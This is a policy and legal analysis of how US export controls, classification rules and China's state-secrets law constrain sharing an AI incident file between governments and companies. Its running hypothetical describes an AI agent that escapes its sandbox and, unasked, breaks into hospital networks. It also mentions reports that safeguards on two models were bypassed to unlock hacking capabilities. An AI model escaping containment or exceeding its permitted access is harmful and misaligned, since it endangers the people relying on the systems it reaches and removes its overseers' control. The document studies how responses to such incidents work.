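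In a submission to the White House science office, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked for general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so that vetted staff could avoid a "lengthy license approval process" (Lehane, 2025). He gave no figures or examples, and a company asking for an exemption has a reason to stress the burden. Still, the request suggests that at least one developer took the problem seriously enough to raise it with the government.

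The argument is weaker for allies under the EAR than the examples suggest. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that certain biological technologies need no licence for members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that coordinate controls on chemical and biological materials. Canada and Britain are both members, so the Canadian in the ricin example may well need no licence. The delay matters most for specialists from countries outside the group, such as China, and for anything under the ITAR. Agencies can also authorise repeated transfers to named people for several years. A developer that tests every new model could therefore wait only once for each expert, provided that later tests stay within the terms, but it cannot plan this way for an accident.

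One difficulty would remain even if every tester were American, because the EAR forbid US persons anywhere from knowingly providing services that may assist the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that testing a model should not count as such a service, but BIS has not said so, and they worry that a researcher who gets a model to describe a dangerous modification may fear prosecution.

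### Can allied institutes see more?

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, would be an obvious place to send an incident file for a second opinion. The institute can see far more than a Chinese laboratory can, but not everything, whether the developer emails the file to London or shows it to the institute's British staff in San Francisco.

The Australia Group's treatment under the EAR removes most of the problem for pathogen technology. The EAR also contain a licence exception for foreign ministries and agencies that work with the US or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefence. The institute might qualify for it when the material is for official use, but a private evaluator in London would find it harder to qualify.

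Allied status helps less with the sandbox escape, because the intrusion-software controls apply to every country except Canada. A Canadian tester could read how the agent got out, but a British tester would first have to establish which exemption or exception covered her. If the institute were helping to contain the agent, the incident-response exemption would probably apply. If it wanted to try the same escape on other companies' models, it would have to rely on a licence exception.

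Being from an allied country helps a reader least when the incident file involves military biological agents. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the ITAR exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. If a transcript contained a method for weaponising anthrax, the developer would need the State Department's authorisation before showing it to a British government scientist.

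The institute also has to consider its own foreign staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* describes a company in one country that receives controlled US technology and needs to show it to a worker from another country who is not a permanent employee. Showing it to the worker is known as a deemed re-export, and the company must first get any licence it would need to send the technology to the worker's country. The EAR exempt some releases of this kind, so the institute would have to check the status of, say, a Chinese researcher on a short contract before putting her on the case.

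### Is the rule worth its cost?

The argument for the rule is that an engineer who has learned how to make something can take that knowledge home, and customs officers cannot stop it. BIS says in its FAQs that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. Without the rule, a foreign government could send an employee to learn technology it is not allowed to buy. The EAR do not forbid companies from hiring foreigners, and BIS intends to approve license applications that carry no serious risk. Bloomfield and colleagues add that fear of an illegal export gives companies a reason to find out what information foreign users can get from their models.

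The main objection is that legal status is a crude measure of risk. A Chinese citizen with a green card may read everything the EAR covers, while a colleague of ten years who is still waiting for hers may not. BIS judges the individual once someone applies for a license, looking at education, employment and military service. That is a sensible way to decide who should have access to a chip design for several years, but an incident team needs an answer the same evening.

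The rule also prevents developers from consulting some experts at all. Steve Eisner, Stanford's director of export compliance, said in 2018 that Stanford, Harvard and MIT had a policy of not taking export-controlled work, because they wanted every student to be able to take part (Axios, *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research*, 2018). A university biologist who is willing to help judge a transcript may have to refuse once the developer labels it as controlled.

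Homeland Security Newswire, citing The Information, reports that US administration officials floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order.

How much the present rule hampers the response to an emergency depends on who may still read the file. A large developer with plenty of exempt engineers might lose a few hours while they go through the logs. A small testing firm whose only two anthrax specialists are European could have nobody who may lawfully read the transcript its client most needs assessed.

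## Are model weights and access to a model under export control?

No entry on the US control list covers model weights today. One did between January 2025 and November 2026, but before companies had to comply with it, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to switch off two of its models for all customers worldwide. The legal status of item 7 in the incident file, the model itself, can therefore change in a day.

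### The listed control on weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and dealt mostly with chips, but BIS also used it to create ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and usually lets customers use the model over the internet.

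According to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' client alerts, the entry covered closed-weight models whose training took 10^26 or more operations (single arithmetic steps), and exporters needed a licence for every country. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would take nearly four months to reach the threshold. The threshold depends on the computing used to train a model, not on what the model can do. If the developer in the incident file had built its agent on a model trained with fewer operations, 4E091 would not have covered that model, whatever the agent did to the hospital.

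BIS left open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, out of the rule. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the rule does not "in any way inhibit" the publication of such weights. After an accident with an open model, a Chinese laboratory can download the weights and try to reproduce the failure without the developer's help.

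BIS also addressed cloud companies that rent out computing power. The regulatory text of its *AI Diffusion Rule* lists warning signs for exporters, including helping certain foreign-headquartered customers train a model whose weights would fall under 4E091.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. It stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months.

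A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the legal effect of that announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026). GAO concluded that the planned rescission was not yet final, because Commerce had taken none of the formal steps to carry it out. But it held that the promise not to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, because it applied to every exporter and suspended their licensing duties in practice. The Act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress before the rule takes effect, and Congress then has a period in which to reject it.

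Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed but accepted that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force. For those eighteen months, a developer that sent the weights of a large closed model abroad without a licence would have been relying on a press release. A company might accept that risk for an ordinary business deal, but a lawyer approving an urgent transfer to China would have had more reason to hesitate, since a later administration could take a different view.

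BIS removed the entry through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November as a measure on remote access to advanced chips and servers, and the announcement does not mention weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS deleted. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS also deleted section 734.9(l), which had extended the control to some weights produced abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still write a new control on weights later.

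### What happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

While 4E091 was in the regulations but unenforced, the Commerce Department controlled two models through an is-informed letter, which it uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

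The government was worried about hacking. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Someone who used this method could access the models' full cyber capabilities, including finding previously unknown software flaws and writing working exploits for them.

Anthropic said that it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the letter did not restrict. According to The Next Web (2026), the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

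Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It gave no exemption for Fable 5. Anthropic said that the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown reports that on the same day, at the government's request, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first.

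NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Part of its development team works in Canada and had lost access to the models. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the directive aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR.

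No judge ruled on the legal theory behind the letter, and Commerce can use it again. Mayer Brown's account, dated 30 June, treated the licence requirement as still in effect. A week later, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, days after news broke that the government had rescinded the directive.

### Why did lawyers call the letter unprecedented?

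According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce fairly regularly sends is-informed letters to American makers of chips and chip equipment, requiring a licence for sales to particular Chinese buyers. It does not publish the letters, but public restrictions often follow. The Anthropic letter differed in what it controlled, what it counted as an export and whom it applied to.

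Mayer Brown points out that BIS had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Even the Diffusion Rule covered only weights. Information counts as technology only in relation to some other item, and the letter did not identify any item that people need Fable or Mythos to make or use. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before systems like these existed.

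The larger departure was that Commerce's letter treated remote use of Fable 5 as a "release" of controlled technology. Customers never received the model's weights. They sent text to Anthropic's computers and got text back through an API, a connection that lets one program use another over the internet. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The cloud industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the agency's website when the letter went out.

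A bill in Congress supports the lawyers' reading. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items under its authority. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had argued for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed a change in the law. If so, its parent department claimed in June a power that BIS had been asking Congress to grant. This is good evidence of what the agency believed, but it would not settle the matter in court, because legislatures also pass laws to remove doubt about powers an agency already has. The bill was still a proposal in mid-November 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January.

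The letter's reach was also hard to reconcile with its legal grounds. Mayer Brown reports that Commerce cited two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets it require a licence for any item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching a military-intelligence user in certain countries, such as China and Russia. A Canadian programmer at a legal software company is not in such a country and does not work for an intelligence service. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent", although it thinks the finding of a military-intelligence risk had a factual basis in the public record.

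WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity as a service "would not be subject to the EAR". In November, BIS again cast doubt on its advice about remote use. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to roughly 750 H100 chips, to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

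The November rule is a smaller legal step than the June letter, because it applies to chips that the EAR already cover. But BIS also claimed that an October 2023 rule had already barred renting such computing to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticises this claim because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention such services. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past arrangements "contestable". A developer that relies on the 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions to give a Chinese laboratory remote access to a model after an accident risks BIS later declaring that access unlawful too.

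### Was the government right to act this way?

The case for the letter is that it was faster than writing a new control-list entry, which takes months. If the report to officials was accurate, anyone with an account could have used the models to find and attack unknown flaws, and each further day of access would have exposed more systems. Publishing the reason for an urgent restriction could also have revealed to attackers that the safeguards could be bypassed. The second letter fits this reasoning, because it restored Mythos 5 first to organisations that defend critical infrastructure.

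Anthropic disputed the premise and, according to Just Security, described the vulnerabilities as minor and common to other AI models. If that is right, the letter deprived defenders of useful tools for two weeks and did little to stop attackers, who could have used a competitor's model instead. Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its evidence.

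Just Security also asks why Commerce singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and NDTV reports that Anthropic was already suing the administration over a blacklisting that followed its refusal to allow certain military uses of its models. Some observers suspected a political motive, but the known facts are equally consistent with a real security concern about two unusually capable models. Just Security adds that Commerce may have only private orders like this one to use unless the government is willing to consider broader AI safety rules. On that account, much of the fault lies in the lack of a regular procedure, which Congress and the administration could create.

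Mayer Brown reads the letter more narrowly, as an attempt by BIS to restrict what these particular models could produce without claiming control over AI models in general. It suggests that BIS could next publish an entry under the temporary code for unlisted items, stating the technical features that cause concern. Other developers would then know whether their models were covered. By early December BIS had not announced such an entry. The November rule uses the same method as the letters. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS may also impose the new data-centre requirement by informing a company individually.

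### What does this mean for item 7?

Suppose Chinese investigators ask the developer for the model so they can reproduce the attack on the hospital. With 4E091 gone, the weights of an ordinary general-purpose agent match no entry on the control list and are probably EAR99. The developer could lawfully send them to a civilian laboratory that is not on a blacklist. It would need a licence to send them to a laboratory on the Entity List, and possibly to send an agent it had built specifically to deliver intrusion software.

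Even where export law permits the transfer, few developers would want to send a model's weights. The weights are the company's most valuable asset, and in this case the recipient would also get a system that has just broken into a hospital and that nobody yet knows how to contain.

Remote access is the more realistic offer. The Chinese investigators could question the agent, or watch it repeat the task in a closed environment, while the weights stay in California. Under the older advisory opinions this is not an export, although the agent's answers may still contain controlled technology. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule extends to remote access used to supply models to Chinese entities, but a handful of testers would need far less computing than the November threshold.

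A letter on the June pattern would change most of these answers:

| Way of sharing the model | With no letter | With a letter like that of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Send the weights to an unlisted civilian laboratory in China | Probably no licence | Licence |
| Send the weights to a laboratory on the Entity List | Licence | Licence |
| Give a civilian Chinese laboratory remote access | No licence on BIS's older advice | Licence |
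| Let the developer's own foreign engineers use the model | Usually no licence | Licence, unless Commerce exempts them |
| Let US citizens at an American testing firm use the model | No licence | No licence, if the developer can keep access to them alone |

The incident could easily prompt the letter. In June, the prompt was a report that someone could turn two models into hacking tools. A day after the break-in, the developer in the incident file would be reporting that its agent had acted as a hacking tool without being asked. Commerce could act before the hospital's engineers had finished their first call with the developer. Anthropic's foreign employees waited two weeks for their exemption. If the developer closed the model to all its staff because it could not sort them by nationality quickly enough, it could not test a repair while the agent was still loose.

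Commerce could also use a letter to control more than the model. Under section 744.22(b), it could require a licence for the description of the unpatched flaw (item 3) or the exploit code (item 4), both of which the developer could otherwise send to the hospital freely. Officials would have to find an unacceptable risk that Chinese military intelligence would get them, and they might well do so for a working exploit against a widely used program. A letter could not cover the bare fact of the attack, because that fact is not technology. The logs are a less clear case. If remote access to a model's answers is a release of the model, a transcript of those answers may be one too.

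Developers can foresee this, which gives them a reason to delay telling the US government about a dangerous failure. A company that reports one promptly may lose its product worldwide the same day. Staying silent is also risky, because another company may report the problem, as happened with Anthropic's models, and a developer that reports early may gain some say over the terms of any restrictions. One episode is too little to show how often officials would respond to an accident report with a ban.

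Commerce does not publish these letters, so the hospital and the Chinese government might never learn why a developer that had been helping suddenly stopped answering. Anthropic announced in June that it had received an order, but if a company kept quiet about one, the Chinese government would have to guess whether the company had stopped answering because of its lawyers, the US government or something the agent was still doing.

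## What does US classification law stop officials from telling other governments?

After a developer gives an incident file to the US government, classification law governs much of what officials may share with other governments, such as China's or Australia's. That law normally does not cover the developer's own findings, except for data on nuclear weapons, so most of the difficulty comes from what officials add to them.

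### Who can classify information, and what can they classify?

Presidents run the classification system through executive orders. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* names nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute, as the most notable exception. The current rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which no president had publicly replaced by early December 2026.

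Under the order, officials may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have "original classification authority", which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate it in writing. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had someone produce it. The information must fall into one of eight categories. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that an unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. An official who seriously doubts the need for secrecy is supposed to leave the information unclassified.

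The categories are wide and include intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the weaknesses of infrastructure. Information about an AI agent that can enter hospital networks through a common remote-access program could fit several of them. The ownership condition keeps the developer's file out. The developer recorded the logs on its own machines for its own purposes, so no official can classify the company's copy just because its contents are alarming.

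The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law, an administrative error or an embarrassment. If a government test had set the agent loose, that alone would not be a lawful reason for secrecy. A foreign government can do little to enforce this rule. Only people who already have authorised access can formally challenge a classification, and intelligence agencies do not have to review documents for declassification when a foreign government asks.

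Most classification carries over from material that is already secret. Anyone who extracts or summarises a secret must copy its marking to the new document, which the order calls derivative classification. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. An incident report is therefore most likely to become secret when an analyst pastes in a paragraph from a secret document.

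### How does a company's incident become secret?

The simplest way for incident details to become classified is for the incident to happen in secret work. In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. If the agent had escaped on one of those networks, the company would have produced the logs for the government, and they would probably contain secrets from the start. Engineers who found the same fault in the commercial version could still report it to a foreign hospital, but they would want records showing they had found it there.

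A government contractor can also delay sharing its own information. If contractors or grantees think information they originated needs classifying, the Obama administration's order requires them to protect it as if it were secret and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The ownership condition should exclude a purely commercial accident, but a cautious contractor might send the file in anyway and tell the hospital nothing for a month.

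In a joint investigation, a developer might give its logs to the FBI, and investigators might add what an intelligence agency knows about the AI agent's movements. The combined report would be secret because of the added paragraphs, although the developer's logs would not be. Officials have to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, put the secret material in a separate annex if there is only a small amount of it. If they do this well, they can send the unclassified portions abroad without rewriting the report.

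Officials can also classify a collection of facts that are harmless on their own if together they reveal a connection that is itself secret. If five companies each sent Washington a list of addresses the agent reached, the merged list might show that nearly all the victims supply one Chinese ministry. Officials could classify the merged list, but each company could still share its own.

A warning from China can also become classified. When a foreign government supplies information in confidence, US officials treat it as "foreign government information", and the executive order on classification presumes that unauthorised disclosure would damage national security. If a Chinese developer's AI agent broke into an American hospital, this could delay the warning from reaching the hospital's engineers. The order allows officials to show such information to people without clearances who need it,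 as long as it still gets the protection the foreign government requires. Chinese officials could avoid the delay by stating in the warning that the hospital's staff may read it.

### What does the June 2026 executive order keep secret?

Government testing is now the most regular way officials learn secrets about a private model. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily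 give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The order's text makes the benchmarking secret, but not the model or the developer's own tests of it. The order also requires confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the government's access to models. These terms seem meant to protect the developer's property, and breaching them is different from leaking a classified document.

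Suppose the developer in the incident file had submitted its agent three weeks before the accident, and the NSA had found it unusually good at breaking into remote-access programs. That finding would belong to the government. Under the order, officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the developer might have received a detailed report, only a yes or no on whether the agent met the threshold, or nothing. If it received a secret report, it would have to leave the finding out of its account of the containment failure (item 6). Chinese readers would then miss the clearest advance warning and have no sign that anything was left out.

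The order does not mention sharing assessments with foreign governments, so the ordinary classification rules apply. This complicates the incident channel, because Bessent expects the two sides to exchange testing methods and the main American method for cyber capabilities is now secret. US negotiators would need permission to release part of it, or would have to offer something else. The obvious alternative source is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, although Asia Society notes reports that officials told CAISI in June to pause publishing its evaluations.

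The White House has also said little about the voluntary framework under which companies submit their models. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to publish results or say whether companies had taken part. Companies can evidently discuss some of it, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

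There is a reasonable case for a secret benchmark. Asia Society says a published threshold could reveal how the United States conducts and defends against cyber operations, and a columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes a similar point about offensive capabilities. The columnist also concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities check the work. That would help with accuracy, but the reviewers would also be cleared Americans, so the results would be no easier to send abroad.

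### What if the agent wrote about nuclear weapons?

The ownership condition has one large exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or removed from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the definition applies no matter who produced the data, and no official has to mark them first.

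The government has applied this to private information. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer said he had used only public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other people published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the theory. In 2001 the Energy Department classified privately developed information about SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium from an Australian company.

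No court has decided whether the Act covers text that an AI model writes, but nothing in the definition excludes it. Under the government's reading, if the agent's transcript (item 5) included a workable design for part of a bomb, that passage would be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it on the developer's own servers, and nobody without the right clearance should read it. Export control alone would let the company's US citizens and green card holders read it.

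When an AI model answers a question about nuclear weapons, the incident is hard to explain to another government. The developer can report the user, the date and the fact that the model answered, but a foreign ministry will then ask whether the answer was right. A false design may not count as data on weapons, but only a specialist can tell whether a design is false, and the specialist's judgment may itself be secret. US officials who work with nuclear secrets generally refuse to confirm or deny the accuracy of such material in public. The developer's safest course is to seal the transcript and call the Energy Department before sending any of it.

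Classified testing of AI models can produce methods that people without clearances can use. According to Asia Society, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories since April 2024 to test Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment. The agency and Anthropic also built classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear conversations, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

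Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange with China, because neither country wants such knowledge to spread. The two countries do share that interest, but US law restricts exchange most tightly on nuclear weapons. Officials can discuss how they filter requests or respond to a report, but they cannot send China the examples that would show whether a filter works.

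### How can officials share a secret with another government?

Foreign officials do not hold US clearances, so the US government has to decide separately to share a secret with them. Under the Obama administration's classification order, an agency may pass another agency's secret to a foreign government if a statute, a directive or the president permits it, or if the originating agency consents.

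The main directive for intelligence is Intelligence Community Directive 403, which the director of national intelligence issued in 2013. Designated officers decide whether to show an assessment to a foreign official or hand over a copy. A document's markings often determine the answer in advance. "REL TO" followed by country codes means those countries may have the document, while "NOFORN" means no foreigner may. "ORCON" means the originating agency controls further distribution, so a State Department official with such a document has to ask that agency before forwarding it, even inside the US government.

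The National Disclosure Policy, administered by an interagency committee led by the Pentagon, governs the sharing of military secrets with other governments. It sets limits by country and type of information. Officers can approve releases within those limits, but anything beyond them needs an exception. Among other things, the policy requires that a release serve US interests and that the recipient protect the information about as well as the United States does. China would struggle to meet the last requirement, since a warning is meant for Chinese officials to pass on to people the United States has never vetted.

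Declassification, by contrast, ends the secrecy for everyone. The official who classified the information can declassify it, as can that official's successor or supervisor. The director of national intelligence can declassify intelligence after consulting the head of the agency it came from. Under the order, information that still meets the test for secrecy should normally stay secret, but in exceptional cases an agency head may decide that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. Declassification can happen quickly when leaders want it. In early 2022 the Biden administration released intelligence on Russian preparations to invade Ukraine while they were still under way.

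| Route | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share intelligence as a secret | Common; agreements oblige Australia to protect it | No comparable agreement; a senior official would have to approve the particular disclosure |
| Share military secrets | Officers can approve releases within set limits | Needs an exception; a 1999 law also limits what the Pentagon may reveal in contacts with the Chinese armed forces |
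| Obtain the originating agency's consent | Often given in advance by a marking | Case by case, and unlikely if the information reveals American access to Chinese networks |
| Declassify | Seldom necessary | The most realistic route, but attackers can read the result too |
| Share Restricted Data on weapon design | Not available to a country without nuclear weapons, though Britain has had an agreement since 1958 | No agreement permits it |

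Officials can also write a sanitised version, which leaves out the source and keeps what the recipient can act on.

An official who discloses classified information to a foreign government risks prison unless the disclosure follows one of these routes or falls under the order's clause for emergencies that threaten life. The Internal Security Act of 1950 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for federal employees to give such information to a foreign government's representative without authorisation. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the employee meant harm.

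The Espionage Act of 1917 applies to everyone, including the developer's cleared staff. It protects information "relating to the national defense", and the most serious charge, delivering such information to a foreign government, carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment or, in some cases, death. Prosecutors can rely on the defendant having had reason to believe that the information would help a foreign nation, even if it would not injure the United States. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court held that it does not matter whether that nation is a friend or an enemy. Good intentions would therefore be a poor defence for an engineer who sends item 8 to the hospital. The Atomic Energy Act sets separate penalties, also up to life imprisonment, for offences involving Restricted Data.

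### Do officials classify too much?

Critics have made this complaint for decades, and the government now concedes much of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute says the bipartisan Moynihan Commission found a "culture of secrecy" in the executive branch nearly thirty years ago and asked Congress to write classification rules into law, which Congress has not done. The institute also says the CIA has overruled the State Department's decisions to release documents. Two agencies could disagree in the same way over an AI incident, and officials could not share the details until one agency gave way.

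ExecutiveGov quotes a memo of 5 October 2026 in which the deputy secretary of war, Steve Feinberg, blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications" that trap vital data. An Air Force notice in August mentioned high error rates and frequent overclassification. Feinberg proposes a set of AI-aided tools that will become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions if a pilot succeeds. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described a system meant to help the department manage its growing volume of secrets. The institute would go further by penalizing agencies that habitually overclassify and rewarding employees who successfully challenge a marking.

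Better tools may make markings more accurate, but an analyst will still have little reason to risk releasing information to help a foreign hospital. Nobody is likely to discipline her for needlessly marking a paragraph Secret, but a wrong release could end her career. The critics' evidence is also limited, because the 2017 figures count decisions without showing how many were wrong, and neither the figures nor the Pentagon's admissions concern warnings to other countries.

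Officials who defend secrecy warn about the damage careless releases can do. In July, Trump said that Bill Pulte, then acting director of national intelligence, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, that someone who didn't care about "blowing up cyber exploits" or about foreign relationships could declassify a lot. Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, has since removed a team that was declassifying old intelligence files because he considered the work wasteful, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*. Those files have little to do with urgent warnings, but three directors have held the power to declassify intelligence since June, and a Chinese official could not safely assume that the next one would treat a request as the last one did.

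### Items 8 and 5 of the incident file

Only officials can release item 8, the intelligence assessment. The developer's cleared employees cannot give it to the hospital or to their own uncleared colleagues. If Australian hospitals were on the list, an officer could probably send the assessment to the Australian government the same day, and its marking might already allow this. Before it could be sent to China, a senior official would have to decide that the warning justified revealing what American intelligence can see.

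That decision need not cover the whole document. If the developer's logs already show that the agent reached 30 of the 40 affected networks, the developer can send a warning about those 30 from its own records without revealing an intelligence source. The decision is harder for the other ten, which the logs don't show. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, proposes limiting such a channel to factual technical information and excluding intelligence exchange and attribution. It would also place the channel in civilian agencies, with the State Department leading and CAISI supplying the expertise. These limits would make most messages easier to clear, but the owners of those ten networks might not be warned.

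The developer can reveal a secret without sending any document. If the hospital asks an engineer who has read the assessment whether it should check anything else, an honest answer may disclose classified information, and an evasive one may suggest that there is something to find. The developer should therefore keep the people who talk to the hospital out of the briefing.

The developer's logs (item 5) stay unclassified after a government laboratory has analysed a copy. The laboratory's report is government information, and officials can classify it if it meets the other conditions, for example because it compares the agent's methods with those of a secret American hacking tool. If the laboratory returns the logs with secret notes in the margin, the annotated copy is secret too. The developer should keep an untouched original with a dated record of where it came from, and send extracts from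 that original to the hospital.

Officials who wanted to stop even this could ask the company to wait, or the Commerce Department could try sending a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. Officials could not classify the original logs unless the laboratory found nuclear weapons data in them. If it did, the government could treat every copy as Restricted Data, including any the developer had already sent to China.

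## What do China's secrecy and data laws let Chinese firms and officials say abroad?

In the reverse case, a Chinese developer's agent has broken into an American hospital. The developer may tell the hospital what happened and which machines the agent reached, unless an official has classified those facts. It needs a Chinese authority's approval to give its records to the FBI. The American developer could describe the unpatched flaw (item 3) to a Chinese hospital without a licence, but Chinese rules make it much harder for the Chinese developer to describe the same flaw to an American hospital.

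### When does an accident become a state secret?

Under Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), a state secret is a matter of national security and interests that officials have identified by legal procedure and only a limited number of people may know for a set time. Article 13 lists the fields it can come from: major state decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, state security work and criminal investigations. The national secrecy administration can add others. Officials have to classify a matter in one of these fields if its leakage "may harm" the country's security and interests. Unlike the American order, the article does not require them to be able to describe the harm.

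The secrecy administration, alone or with the ministries, draws up detailed lists of what counts as secret in each sector. Under the National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), the classification rules in force since May 2025, these lists can be secret, and officials disclose them only to those concerned. A private developer may therefore be unable to check whether its kind of accident is on a list. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) argues that the ambiguous definition of state secrets also gives the government discretion over whom to prosecute.

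The developer cannot classify anything itself. The full Chinese text of the law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024), gives that power to the heads of state bodies and of organisations that handle state secrets, and to their appointees (Article 16). The police and state security authorities can also classify matters within their own work (Article 17). An ordinary AI company's logs therefore stay unclassified until an official acts, unless the company produced them in a classified project. Officials are most likely to act when the police open a case, because criminal investigations are one of the fields the law lists.

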